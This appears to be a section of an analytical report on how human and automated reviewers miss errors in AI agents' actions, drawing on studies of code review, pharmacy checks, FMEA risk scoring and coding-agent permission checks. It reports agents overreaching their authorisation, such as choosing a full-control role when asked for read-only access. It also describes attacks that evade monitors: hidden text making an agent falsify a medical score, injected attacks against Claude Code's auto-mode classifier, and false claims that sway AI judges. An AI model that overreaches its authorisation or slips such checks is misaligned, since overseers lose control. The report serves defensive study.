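There is fair but indirect evidence that most of the errors people approve are convincing ones. Experiments such as the reading task by Wen and colleagues show that people miss an error more often when it is presented more convincingly. But nobody has counted the convincing errors among the actions people approve in ordinary work with agents, and reviewers who don't look at an action will approve visible errors almost as readily as convincing ones.

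There is stronger evidence that reviewers often approve severe errors. In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Each of the two medical emergencies was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages.

The claim that severe errors get through more often than mild ones is unproven, and two experiments on other questions give some evidence against it. In one, experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught large errors more often than small ones. In the other, Yan's participants approved a nearly harmless phone call far more often than the agent's other unrequested actions.

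Writers sometimes make the claim anyway. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives the example of an AI that suggests a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who needs to be seen after three. The suggestion looks reasonable, but the patient could lose some sight because of the delay. The study warns that such errors could pass a doctor's first scrutiny, but acknowledges that its data mainly captured obvious ones. An error can be both subtle and dangerous, as in this example, but many errors are only one or the other.

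### How severe people thought the attacks were

Li and colleagues had 303 participants work with agents that an attack had compromised. They also asked people to rate the severity of each attack from 1 to 5. Across the nine scenarios, participants noticed the more severe attacks somewhat more often, which counts against the claim that severe errors are more likely to be missed.

Despite this relation, participants usually missed the attack they rated most severe. Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high risk score for a patient who was not severely depressed. Participants gave this attack an average severity of 4.33, but only 7.3% noticed anything wrong, which is no better than the 8.6% who noticed an attack across all the scenarios with the weakest warning.

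Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap between awareness and action, in which people know a task is risky but don't behave more safely. The severity ratings are poor evidence for that. In the sample questionnaire, which is for the cover-letter task, participants read a description of the attack before rating how severe such a problem would be in real job-application systems. If the other questionnaires used the same order, a participant could rate a falsified medical score as very severe without having sensed any danger during the task.

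Asking for severity ratings afterwards could also create an artificial correlation, if people who spotted an attack rated it more severe because they had spotted it. This effect is probably tiny, because so few people spotted anything. Even if noticing an attack raised a person's rating by a full point, an extra 5% of participants noticing it would raise its average severity rating by only 0.05.

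The small number of scenarios is a bigger problem. With nine scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the paper's text reports a positive correlation but not its size. Different people also rated different scenarios, because each participant did one of three fixed sets of tasks. The set with the medical scenario went to people with relevant backgrounds.

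People also missed so many attacks that the average severity of the missed ones could hardly differ from the average for all attacks. Suppose two equally common attacks have severities of 3 and 4.3, and people miss 94% of the milder one and 90% of the more severe one. The average severity is 3.65 for all the attacks and 3.64 for the missed ones. The relation between severity and how often attacks are missed might be much stronger, in either direction, among more attentive reviewers.

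### Security defects that code reviewers caught and missed

Software projects record who reviewed each change and what they said, so researchers can look for both the defects that reviewers caught and those they let through. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) did this for Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's laptops.

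The researchers searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 words and phrases related to security, read the promising matches, and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. To find defects that reviewers had missed, they took 239 security bugs that the project later fixed and traced them to 374 approved changes that introduced them. The table gives the counts for ten of the 15 types of defect.

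| Type of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be unsafe | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel processes | 109 | 13 |
| Race conditions (results that depend on timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong calculations, such as of memory size | 65 | 17 |
| Exposing something to the wrong part of a system | 15 | 35 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
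| Poor control of who has access | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |
| Failing to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Reviewers did well at finding defects that a few lines of code could reveal, but badly at finding those that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it. Unchecked input, poor access control and use after release account for 192 of the 374 missed defects but only 20 of the 516 caught ones. This is good evidence from real work that errors which look correct make up a large part of the defects that reviewers approve, although Paul and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing which types reviewers had missed.

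These counts don't give miss rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately. If they had found twice as many missed defects, the right-hand column would have doubled without any change in the reviewers' performance. Comparing types of defect is safer, because that doubling wouldn't change the ratio between their odds of being missed. There were 58 missed access-control defects for every 8 caught, and 10 missed race conditions for every 73 caught, so the odds of a miss were about 53 times as high for access control.

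The ratio could still be misleading if the search found some types more easily than others. The search terms included "race" and the names of several unsafe functions, but not "validate" or "sanitise". The search may therefore have missed some cases where a reviewer asked a programmer to check an input, which would exaggerate the differences in the table.

Paul and colleagues did not grade the severity of defects, and a defect's type is a poor guide to its severity. An unsafe function can let a program overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and unchecked input can let an attacker send commands to a database. Both can be serious, but reviewers caught every recorded case of one and missed most of the other. The study therefore doesn't show whether the missed defects were more severe than those caught.

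Public vulnerability databases often include severity scores, but they wouldn't allow a comparison of missed and caught defects either. Of the 374 approved changes, 124 had an entry in one, but a defect that a reviewer catches before release normally wouldn't. As with other records of mistakes, the data also include only the missed defects that somebody later found, which may be more severe than missed defects overall.

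Two of the study's findings hint at how severity and detection might be related. The best predictor of a miss was the number of directories a change touched, and changes that touch many directories may also do more harm. But the odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high if the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more cautious. An obvious danger might have the same effect.

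Studies of code written by agents have more often measured how reviewers treat it than which defects they miss. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) compares how often projects accepted changes proposed by agents and by people.

| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Related to security | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Other | 77.3% | 83.5% |

The gap in acceptance rates between agents and people is nearly three times as large for security, and the paper concludes that reviewers examine agents' security work especially closely. If so, they should miss fewer errors where the stakes are higher. But agents may also write worse security changes, and acceptance rates don't show which changes, accepted or rejected, contained errors.

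Researchers who compare caught and missed defects in agents' code will have to allow for differences in how much review each agent gets. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that changes by GitHub's Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those by Codex and Devin typically got one or two quick reviews. If the agents with the least review also made the most severe errors, a study that pooled the agents would find that severe errors are missed more often, even if severity didn't affect any individual reviewer's chance of catching an error.

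### Medication errors in a hospital pharmacy

Jennifer Cina and colleagues published the study closest to a direct test in 2006. They observed a hospital pharmacy for seven months while technicians filled 140,755 doses of medicine and a pharmacist checked them. The researchers also looked for errors themselves, so they knew about the ones the pharmacist missed. A panel of physicians then judged how much harm the errors could have done.

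AHRQ's *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary from a US government health agency, gives the main counts.

| | Errors | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 5,075 | 4,016 | 1,059 | 21% |
| Potentially life-threatening | 26 | 24 | 2 | 8% |

The lower row is correct only if the 26 life-threatening errors include those the pharmacist caught, as the summary's wording suggests. If they do, the pharmacist missed life-threatening errors less than half as often as errors in general. One of the 26, an adult-strength medicine for the newborn intensive care unit, may help to explain this, because the size of the mistake made it both dangerous and easier to notice.

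But 26 life-threatening errors is a very small sample. If the pharmacist missed 21% of errors of every kind, there would be about a 7% chance of missing two or fewer of the 26. Four more misses would have put the rate for life-threatening errors slightly above the average. The researchers would have needed about 60 life-threatening errors to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large, which would have meant observing more than 300,000 doses at this pharmacy.

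Another 70 of the missed errors were serious but not life-threatening. AHRQ gives no matching figure for the errors the pharmacist caught, so these 70 can't strengthen the comparison. But they show that a reviewer can be better than average at catching the worst errors and still miss 72 serious or life-threatening ones in seven months.

*Nature of dispensing errors in selected hospitals providing free healthcare* reports 3,507 prescribing errors that pharmacists at three Sri Lankan hospitals did not detect. Of these, 3,427 (98%) carried no immediate harm and were mostly incomplete prescriptions, although the pharmacists also missed 18 clinically significant drug interactions. The study graded only the missed errors, so the caught ones may have been just as mild. Some of the 98% may not be failures of detection, since a pharmacist can notice that a prescription lacks a detail and decide that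 it doesn't matter.

### Doctors checking text written by AI

In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, an error's severity seems to have made little difference to whether doctors corrected it in the AI's drafts. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal properly with each of the four planted errors, which ranged from a misspelt medicine to a missed emergency. A study with four errors and 20 doctors would probably have revealed a very strong relation between severity and detection, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

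Severe errors might still be harder to catch if they tend to be the kind reviewers overlook. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, and omissions may be especially hard to notice.

The available figures give no clear sign that omissions are harder to find than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compiles published detection rates and notes that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions and factual errors about equally often, finding a quarter to a third of each. In another study, clinicians who could consult the source document found 50.4% of omissions. The studies used different texts and tasks, so the higher figure doesn't show that omissions are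 easy to find.

It is also uncertain how common omissions are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI products. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they verified, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard they applied.

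The standard for what counts as an error affects any comparison of severity. A strict standard leaves out most mild errors. A lenient one may include many trivial errors that reviewers saw and chose to leave alone, which would make approved errors look mild on average even if reviewers were missing a large share of the dangerous ones.

### Grading harm without knowing the outcome

The easiest way to measure an error's severity is to record the harm it did, but this makes it meaningless to compare the errors reviewers caught with the ones they missed. The University of Toronto describes a study of 98,097 reported errors and near misses in community pharmacies. Staff stopped 82% before they reached the patient, and 0.95% were associated with harm. A wrong dose that never leaves the pharmacy can't hurt anyone, so the harmful cases presumably all came from the 18% that got through. That would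 mean about 5% of the errors that reached a patient were associated with harm, compared with none of those that staff stopped. There would be a difference like this even if staff caught errors at random, so it isn't evidence that reviewers let through the worst errors.

Researchers need to grade the harm an error could have done. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that did so. Physicians who used an AI note-taker evaluated 356 of its notes and rated each error they noticed by how much it could harm the patient if nobody corrected it. The pilot therefore has no harm ratings for the errors they missed.

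Tests of AI agents can have a similar gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' safety by combining how often they break a rule with how severe the violations are. A low-severity violation counts for 0.25, a medium one for 0.5 and a high one for 1. The score doesn't account for whether a person would have noticed the violation, so two agents with the same score could still cause very different amounts of harm when people review their actions.

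*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) sets out a better study design for medical AI. Clinicians judge the potential harm of a decision using only the evidence available when the system made it. They can also write their own correction before seeing one drafted by a model. The study then checks whether oversight removed the error and whether a new problem of at least moderate severity appeared in the next two steps, because a reviewer who catches a mild error may replace it with a worse one.

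A company could apply much of this to its agents by giving specialists a random sample of proposed actions, both approved and refused. The specialists would identify the wrong ones and grade their potential harm without knowing what the reviewer decided. The miss rate at each grade would show whether reviewers miss severe errors more or less often than minor ones. The main obstacle, which Cina and colleagues also faced, is likely to be that severe errors are so rare that even a large sample contains only a few. Planting harmless imitations of severe errors would provide more cases, as long as the reviewers didn't learn to expect them.

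## Whether a risk rating should count how hard an error is to notice

Engineers and regulators in several fields already rate how easily people notice or avert a failure. Their experience supports including this rating somewhere in a risk assessment. It also shows that combining ratings badly can push a lethal failure down the list of priorities, and that experts often disagree about how noticeable a failure is.

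### Severity, occurrence and detectability

The best-known method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the steps of a process and the ways each could go wrong, then scores every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. The *TG100 Implementation Guide* from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) defines these scales for radiotherapy clinics. Severity is how badly the failure would affect the patient if nobody caught it. Occurrence is how likely its cause is. Detectability is how likely it is that nobody would catch the failure in time, so a 10 means very hard to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

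In the guide's example, a clinic imports scans into its treatment-planning software. Someone could select the wrong patient's images, and the plan would then deliver the wrong dose. This is much like the supplier payment, since there may be nothing wrong with the scan except that it belongs to another patient.

The risk priority number has the same three factors as the expected loss after review, which is the chance of an error times the loss times the miss rate. But FMEA multiplies ranks instead of quantities. Suppose one failure scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, and another scores 4, 3 and 9. The products are 36 and 108, so the milder failure appears to be three times as risky.

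On the scale in the association's full report, a detectability score of 2 means that 0.2% of failures go unnoticed, and a 9 means that 20% do, so a hundredfold difference in the miss rate becomes a 4.5-fold difference in the score. Severity scores don't convert to quantities, since nobody has established how many times worse a 9 is than a 4. It's therefore impossible to tell from the product of the scores whether the milder failure deserves its higher rank because it would go unnoticed far more often, or whether the ranking is badly wrong because the other failure could kill someone.

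The scale would also be a poor fit for agents, because its top score covers every error that goes unnoticed more than 20% of the time. Overall miss rates in the approval experiments ranged from 24%, with the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested, to 86%, for the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. All of them would score 10, so a company couldn't use the scale to tell a good approval screen from a bad one.

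Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker example of the multiplication problem. One failure scores 10, 8 and 3, and another scores 3, 8 and 10, so both products are 240. The first could kill a customer, while the second is a minor annoyance at worst. Carmakers' older rules partly addressed this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies stopped multiplying the three scores together. AIAG (2019), the American body, announced tables that assign an action priority to each combination of scores, with the most weight on severity and the least on detection. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that a team must act on a high priority, or improve its controls, and should act on a medium one. The car industry still counts detection, but detection can now do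 less to offset severity. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists revised tables for scoring detection among the changes.

### Drivers who can't react and medicines that sound alike

Car engineers rate faults in electronic systems differently. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they consider how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the fault matters, and how many people could avert the harm. A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving is rated D, the strictest rating, if fewer than 90% of drivers could normally avoid the accident. It is rated C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could.

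This rating, called controllability, resembles a miss rate because it depends on what an ordinary person would manage in the circumstances. The comparison isn't exact, since a driver usually feels the car pull to one side but may lack the time or skill to correct it, while someone at an approval prompt can always refuse but may see nothing wrong. The standard's use of the rating is still a useful model. When drivers are unlikely to cope, the standard sets stricter requirements for the system's designers instead of simply relying on drivers to concentrate harder.

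Pharmacists and nurses sometimes confuse medicines with similar names, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses software to score how closely each proposed brand name looks and sounds like existing ones. Names with a combined score of at least 70% count as highly similar, and those scoring 55% to 69% as moderately similar. For moderately similar names, the FDA also considers whether the medicines come in overlapping strengths, because a prescription for 10 mg could then be for either one.

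The score doesn't prevent every mix-up. The antidepressant Brintellix was already on sale in the United States when its makers renamed it Trintellix in 2016, because people were confusing it with Brilinta, a medicine that prevents blood clots. Names are also unusually easy to rate, because the agency knows both names in advance and every pharmacist sees the same letters. A company that rates an agent's payments doesn't know which wrong payment the agent will propose, and two reviewers may see different screens.

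### Scoring what AI systems produce

Medical physicists have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) proposed using the radiotherapy method for machine learning and letting a system's interpretability affect its risk score. They also warned that judgements of interpretability can be quite subjective.

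Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted FMEA to clinical text. Eight experts drew up a list of kinds of failure, 14 in its final version, and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then independently applied the list to 36 hospital discharge summaries that an AI model had written from the records of four patients in Geneva. Agreement improved between two rounds of scoring, and was finally moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on their severity and detectability.

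This agreement is encouraging because it shows that trained reviewers can apply a detectability scale to AI-written text in much the same way. But their scores could still be inaccurate, since reviewers who have already found an error may all underestimate how easily a busy doctor would miss it. To test the scores, researchers would have to give the summaries to doctors who didn't know where the errors were and check whether they most often missed the errors rated hardest to detect.

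Schemes for AI agents differ in whether they count detectability. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) varies the risks in test scenarios to see whether agents notice them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems that monitoring software has flagged. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* helps developers decide which agents need real-time monitoring. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates the severity of typical failures.

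| Scheme | Factors in the rating | How difficulty of noticing enters |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Harm intensity, scale, vulnerability of those affected, other systems' dependence, oversight, reversibility | Separately, through features such as ambiguity and distraction |
| Boston and colleagues | Severity, probability, exposure | Not counted |
| Partnership on AI | Stakes, reversibility, what the agent's design lets it do | Indirectly, since more capable agents can fail in subtler ways |
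| Syed and colleagues | Scope of harm, reversibility, the agent's autonomy, detectability | As part of severity |

The scheme by Shang and colleagues defines oversight as the extent to which someone can review or intercept an action before it takes effect. A prompt that showed only the supplier's name and the amount would count as oversight, even though a reviewer couldn't spot a wrong bank account and so wouldn't know to stop the payment.

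Boston and colleagues replaced FMEA's detection score with exposure, meaning how widely and for how long a failure would spread. This makes sense for sorting problems that software has already detected. In their test on accounting documents, the rules sent 243 findings to people and more than 10,000 to automatic tracking. But the researchers had also planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors' output looked the same for those as for clean ones. The system under test was at an early stage, and its other faults obscured any difference. Even so, a scheme that rates only what a monitor has flagged can't prioritize an error that raises no flag.

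Syed and colleagues, by contrast, count detectability as part of severity. They also sort uses of agents into four tiers, describing the lowest as "easily verified" and defining the others by how bad and how permanent the harm is. Mixing these criteria is a problem because a mistake such as deleting the production database is very easy to recognise but would still be a disaster. The schemes also differ on reversibility. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible, but Syed and colleagues put managing financial accounts in a tier for harm that is "significant but recoverable". They describe their ratings of failures as illustrative and unvalidated.

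*FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies faults in the computer systems that run language models, takes the most extreme position. It leaves severity out because severity is "almost entirely determined by detectability". That may be nearly true of a server fault that does a little damage every minute until someone notices, but it describes single actions poorly. A deletion can do all its damage in a second, and the pharmacist observed by Cina and colleagues seems to have missed life-threatening errors less often than other errors.

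### Rating resemblance before anything has gone wrong

An organisation has to set its risk ratings before it sees the errors, and experts do not do this reliably. Faught, Balter and colleagues (2017), in *An FMEA evaluation of intensity modulated radiation therapy dose delivery failures*, asked medical physicists to score 11 ways in which a treatment machine could be slightly out of tolerance. The 181 who answered individually averaged 18 years of experience. For every failure, detectability scores ranged from 1 to at least 9, and each failure ranked as the riskiest for at least one physicist and the least risky for another.

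The physicists had only brief descriptions, and 17% were unfamiliar with FMEA. The reviewers in Geneva had shared definitions, actual texts and a second round, which may be why they agreed much more closely. But they could also see the errors, which a company cannot do when it rates a type of action in advance. Even Dissanayake and colleagues, who wrote their own defects, did not foresee how much harder some would be to find than others.

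Clinics also differ in how they check their work, which could explain some of the physicists' disagreement. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) had experts score 44 possible failures in proton therapy, first with no check on each patient's plan and then with each of three alternative checks. Checking the machine's log files cut the total risk score by 40.3%, physical measurement cut it by 34.7%, and an independent calculation of the dose cut it by 8.5%.

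These are expert opinions rather than measured miss rates, and the researchers warn against reading them as a ranking. The calculation contributed least overall but was essential for some failures that depend on images and dose models. They recommend combining the checks and using each where it works best. For an agent, this means that a detectability score applies to a particular error shown to a particular reviewer on a particular screen, so a type of action such as "supplier payment" has no score of its own.

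A rating based on what the approval prompt shows would be narrower, but easier to get right. A company could take a correct payment, change one detail at a time, and produce the approval prompt for each version, rather than ask experts how noticeable a wrong payment would be. It could then sort the errors into those that leave the prompt unchanged, those that can be seen only by comparing the prompt with another record, and those that make the prompt look obviously wrong. A programmer can do most of this sorting without guessing what people would notice.

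Planted errors could then supply actual miss rates for the most important cases. But this approach covers only the mistakes someone has thought of. Citibank's staff would have had to imagine an operator filling in one field instead of three, and an attacker will look for whatever the company left out.

### Rating consequences alone

There are four main views on what an organisation should do about errors that look correct. The simplest is to rate actions by severity, likelihood and reversibility, without counting how hard an error would be to notice.

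The best argument for leaving detectability out of a risk rating is that an organisation can predict an action's consequences much more reliably than how convincing a mistake will be. A payment of $48,200 is the same size whoever reviews it, and a rule that every payment above $10,000 needs approval is easy to state and audit. A detectability score would change whenever the company redesigned a screen or hired a new clerk. Managers who used one might also relax about severe errors that seem obvious, like the dangerous commands that most of Anthropic's testers approved.

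The main objection is that such a rating is used to decide when to ask a person, but ignores whether the person can notice the error. Managers who rely on the rating would believe they had controlled a risk when they had hardly reduced it. The argument from reliability is also weaker than it looks, because leaving out the miss rate amounts to assuming it is the same for every action, which the experiments show is wrong.

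### Adding a detectability score

A detectability score adds the factor missing from the risk calculation, which is how hard an error is to notice. With it, a company could see which of its approval steps provide real protection, and would have a reason to improve the others.

However, the score could do harm. If a company raised the rating of supplier payments because wrong ones are hard to spot, more of them would normally go to a reviewer, even though the earlier calculations showed that human review is least useful there. Multiplying the score by severity would also recreate the problem that the car industry tried to fix.

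A company can avoid both problems by rating consequences and detectability separately. It would use the consequence rating to decide how strong the protection must be and the detectability rating to decide what kind of protection to use.

| | Reviewers usually notice | Reviewers usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Ask a person, and keep such requests rare | Require an independent check or block the action, because a prompt alone is not enough |
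| Minor harm | Let the agent proceed and correct mistakes later | Let the agent proceed and audit a random sample |

Like the car-safety standard, this arrangement demands more of the system where a person's abilities are limited. It also needs much less precision than a ten-point scale. Nobody has tested it on agents, though, and it depends on someone putting each action in the correct column. An error wrongly marked as noticeable would get the weaker protection, so any untested action probably belongs in the right-hand column.

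### Changing what the reviewer sees

If an error looks correct because the screen leaves something out, the company could address the cause by fixing the screen and leave the rating alone. The best evidence for this fix is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people approved far fewer violations when the screen showed more information.

One way to improve the evidence is to show the approver what an action has done instead of what it is about to do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a test set-up that rolls a command back if the approver blocks it. Similar software could let an approver judge a list of changed files, which reveals much more than a line such as "python3 setup.py". This would work for files and databases, but the company can't roll back an email that a customer has read or money that a thief has withdrawn.

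Better approval screens have also had mixed results. The requirement lists in the web-research experiment repeated the agent's own mistakes, and people still missed most compromised output when alerts interrupted them. A better prompt doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it. New details can also draw attention away from old ones, so a company can't just add every fact that might matter.

This last point weakens the idea that better screens make a new rating unnecessary. Someone has to decide which of an agent's hundreds of actions need a specially designed prompt, and which fact each prompt should make most prominent. To do that sensibly, they must work out which errors reviewers would otherwise miss, which amounts to rating detectability even if they never write down a score.

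### Automated checks and fixed limits

The most radical answer is to stop relying on people for routine approval. Anthropic argues for this with Claude Code's auto mode, in which software reviews each action. It says a person who faces dozens or hundreds of prompts a day stops reading them, while software reviews the last action as thoroughly as the first. In the company's test, the software's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

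Software can also catch some errors that look correct, if it has the right information. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role that gave full control of the account. A hurried reviewer might approve this after seeing only that the request was about billing and that Claude had chosen a role. An automated check compared the request with what the role would allow, and blocked it. For commands that could discard unsaved work, the check is now also given a list of the changes that could be lost.

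The other part of this answer is a set of fixed limits, which hold however reasonable an action looks, provided the software can tell that the action falls into a forbidden class. Anthropic has designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outsider. To take such an action, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own limits. However, fixed limits also stop legitimate exceptions.

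Attacks can still get past the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the check. Across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that these attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be different.

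The company still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if reviewers have only a few important decisions to make and enough time to make them. But the company selects those decisions only by their consequences, not by how hard an error is to notice. People would still review changes to live systems that look routine, and they may have no way of telling when one is wrong.

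Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A project's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and steals every file it can reach. Since fetching files before a test is normal, the error would look correct to software as well as to people. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

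### What automated reviewers miss

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 requests that left the limits of the task unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up old files without saying whose. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went too far, partly because it never checked edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions. Among the actions it did check, it still allowed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

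Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on overreaching actions from real use. Ji and colleagues don't treat this as a contradiction, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in their study the system missed 94.4% of overreaching actions when the request concerned a single object, and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. This pattern would be expected if errors that resemble the right action are harder for software to catch too, since deleting one file too many looks more like ordinary work than deleting a hundred.

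Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, retested the same 128 requests in November 2026 on newer versions of three products. The checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) close to zero for all three, so the checks barely distinguished authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

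The researchers then found that this was because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the agent proposed deleting someone else's files, but nobody had said that it should delete only the user's own. The available information gave no way to tell the wrong action from the right one. The researchers added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again.

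| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without the rule | With the rule | Authorised actions blocked, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier rates because it comes from a new run of the checks on the same actions. Replacing the checking model with a stronger one had not helped. Two of the stronger models missed slightly more than the original, and the third stopped more only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. Adding details about the files, such as who owned them, reduced misses overall only once the rule made those details relevant. With the rule in place, the agents also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions in new runs of the tasks.

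The rules came from the same answer key that defined the errors, so these results are close to the best that clear instructions could achieve. Real users can't foresee every restriction. It is also debatable whether an agent is at fault for breaking a rule that nobody gave it. But the experiment is strong evidence that some errors look correct because nobody has written down what "correct" means, and that neither a person nor a better model can make up for the missing definition.

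Like people, automated reviewers can accept false reassurance. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models pieces of code to check for security flaws, with notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and disputed the note, but they did not investigate when told that a check was present.

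The words "supplier details verified" in an agent's payment request may therefore mislead an automated reviewer as easily as a clerk. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each claim in a separate step and showing the reviewer which claims had failed raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained only about half as much, which could be chance.

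Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They asked AI judges, which could run code and inspect the results, to decide whether an agent had completed its task. One false sentence claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct decisions. In four of five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. In most of the harmful changes by the two Claude models, the judge investigated and reached the right conclusion but still gave the answer attributed to the expert.

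The two studies may differ because their notes contained different kinds of claims. Liu and Gao's false alarms concerned a specific line of code, which a model could look for and find. An expert's general verdict that some requirements were unmet is much harder to refute. In either case, software isn't an independent check if it reads the agent's own account of its work or another reviewer's opinion.

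### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law focuses more on the reviewer than on the error. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for decisions made by people.

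Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy on its own. Teaching people about it gave only partial protection in Skitka's cockpit experiments, and flawed advice still misled physicians trained in AI. The broader duty to make oversight effective is more promising, because a provider would struggle to show it had met this duty without knowing how often overseers catch the system's mistakes. But the article doesn't prescribe a detectability score or a maximum miss rate.

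When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is a better safeguard than a second signature, provided the two people don't work from the same misleading evidence. These requirements would not cover most billing agents, since the Act doesn't list paying invoices as a high-risk use.

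### Protecting the supplier payment

A rating based on consequences would send the $48,200 payment to a reviewer, who would see a familiar supplier and the right amount. A detectability rating would also reflect that she can't catch a wrong bank account on that screen. A better screen could show the account beside the one the company normally pays. An automated check could make the same comparison and hold the payment if the accounts didn't match.

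Software is well suited to this comparison because it requires no judgement about whether an email sounds genuine. In the earlier example, the expected loss after review was 0.36 units per payment. If the comparison stopped 90% of the wrong payments before they reached the reviewer, the loss would fall to 0.036 units, even if she got no better at spotting the rest.

This works only if the record is independent. If the agent can update a supplier's bank details from an email, a forged email will change the record first, and the payment will then match it. The company therefore also needs a fixed limit that lets the agent read the supplier's details but never edit them. When a supplier does change banks, an employee could confirm it by calling a number the company had on file before the email arrived.

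The reviewer would then get fewer prompts, only for payments that had failed the comparison. Each would show the mismatch, so she would have a reason to be suspicious and a specific phone call to make. The comparison wouldn't catch a payment to the right account for goods that never arrived. To catch that, the company would have to check the invoice against its delivery records.
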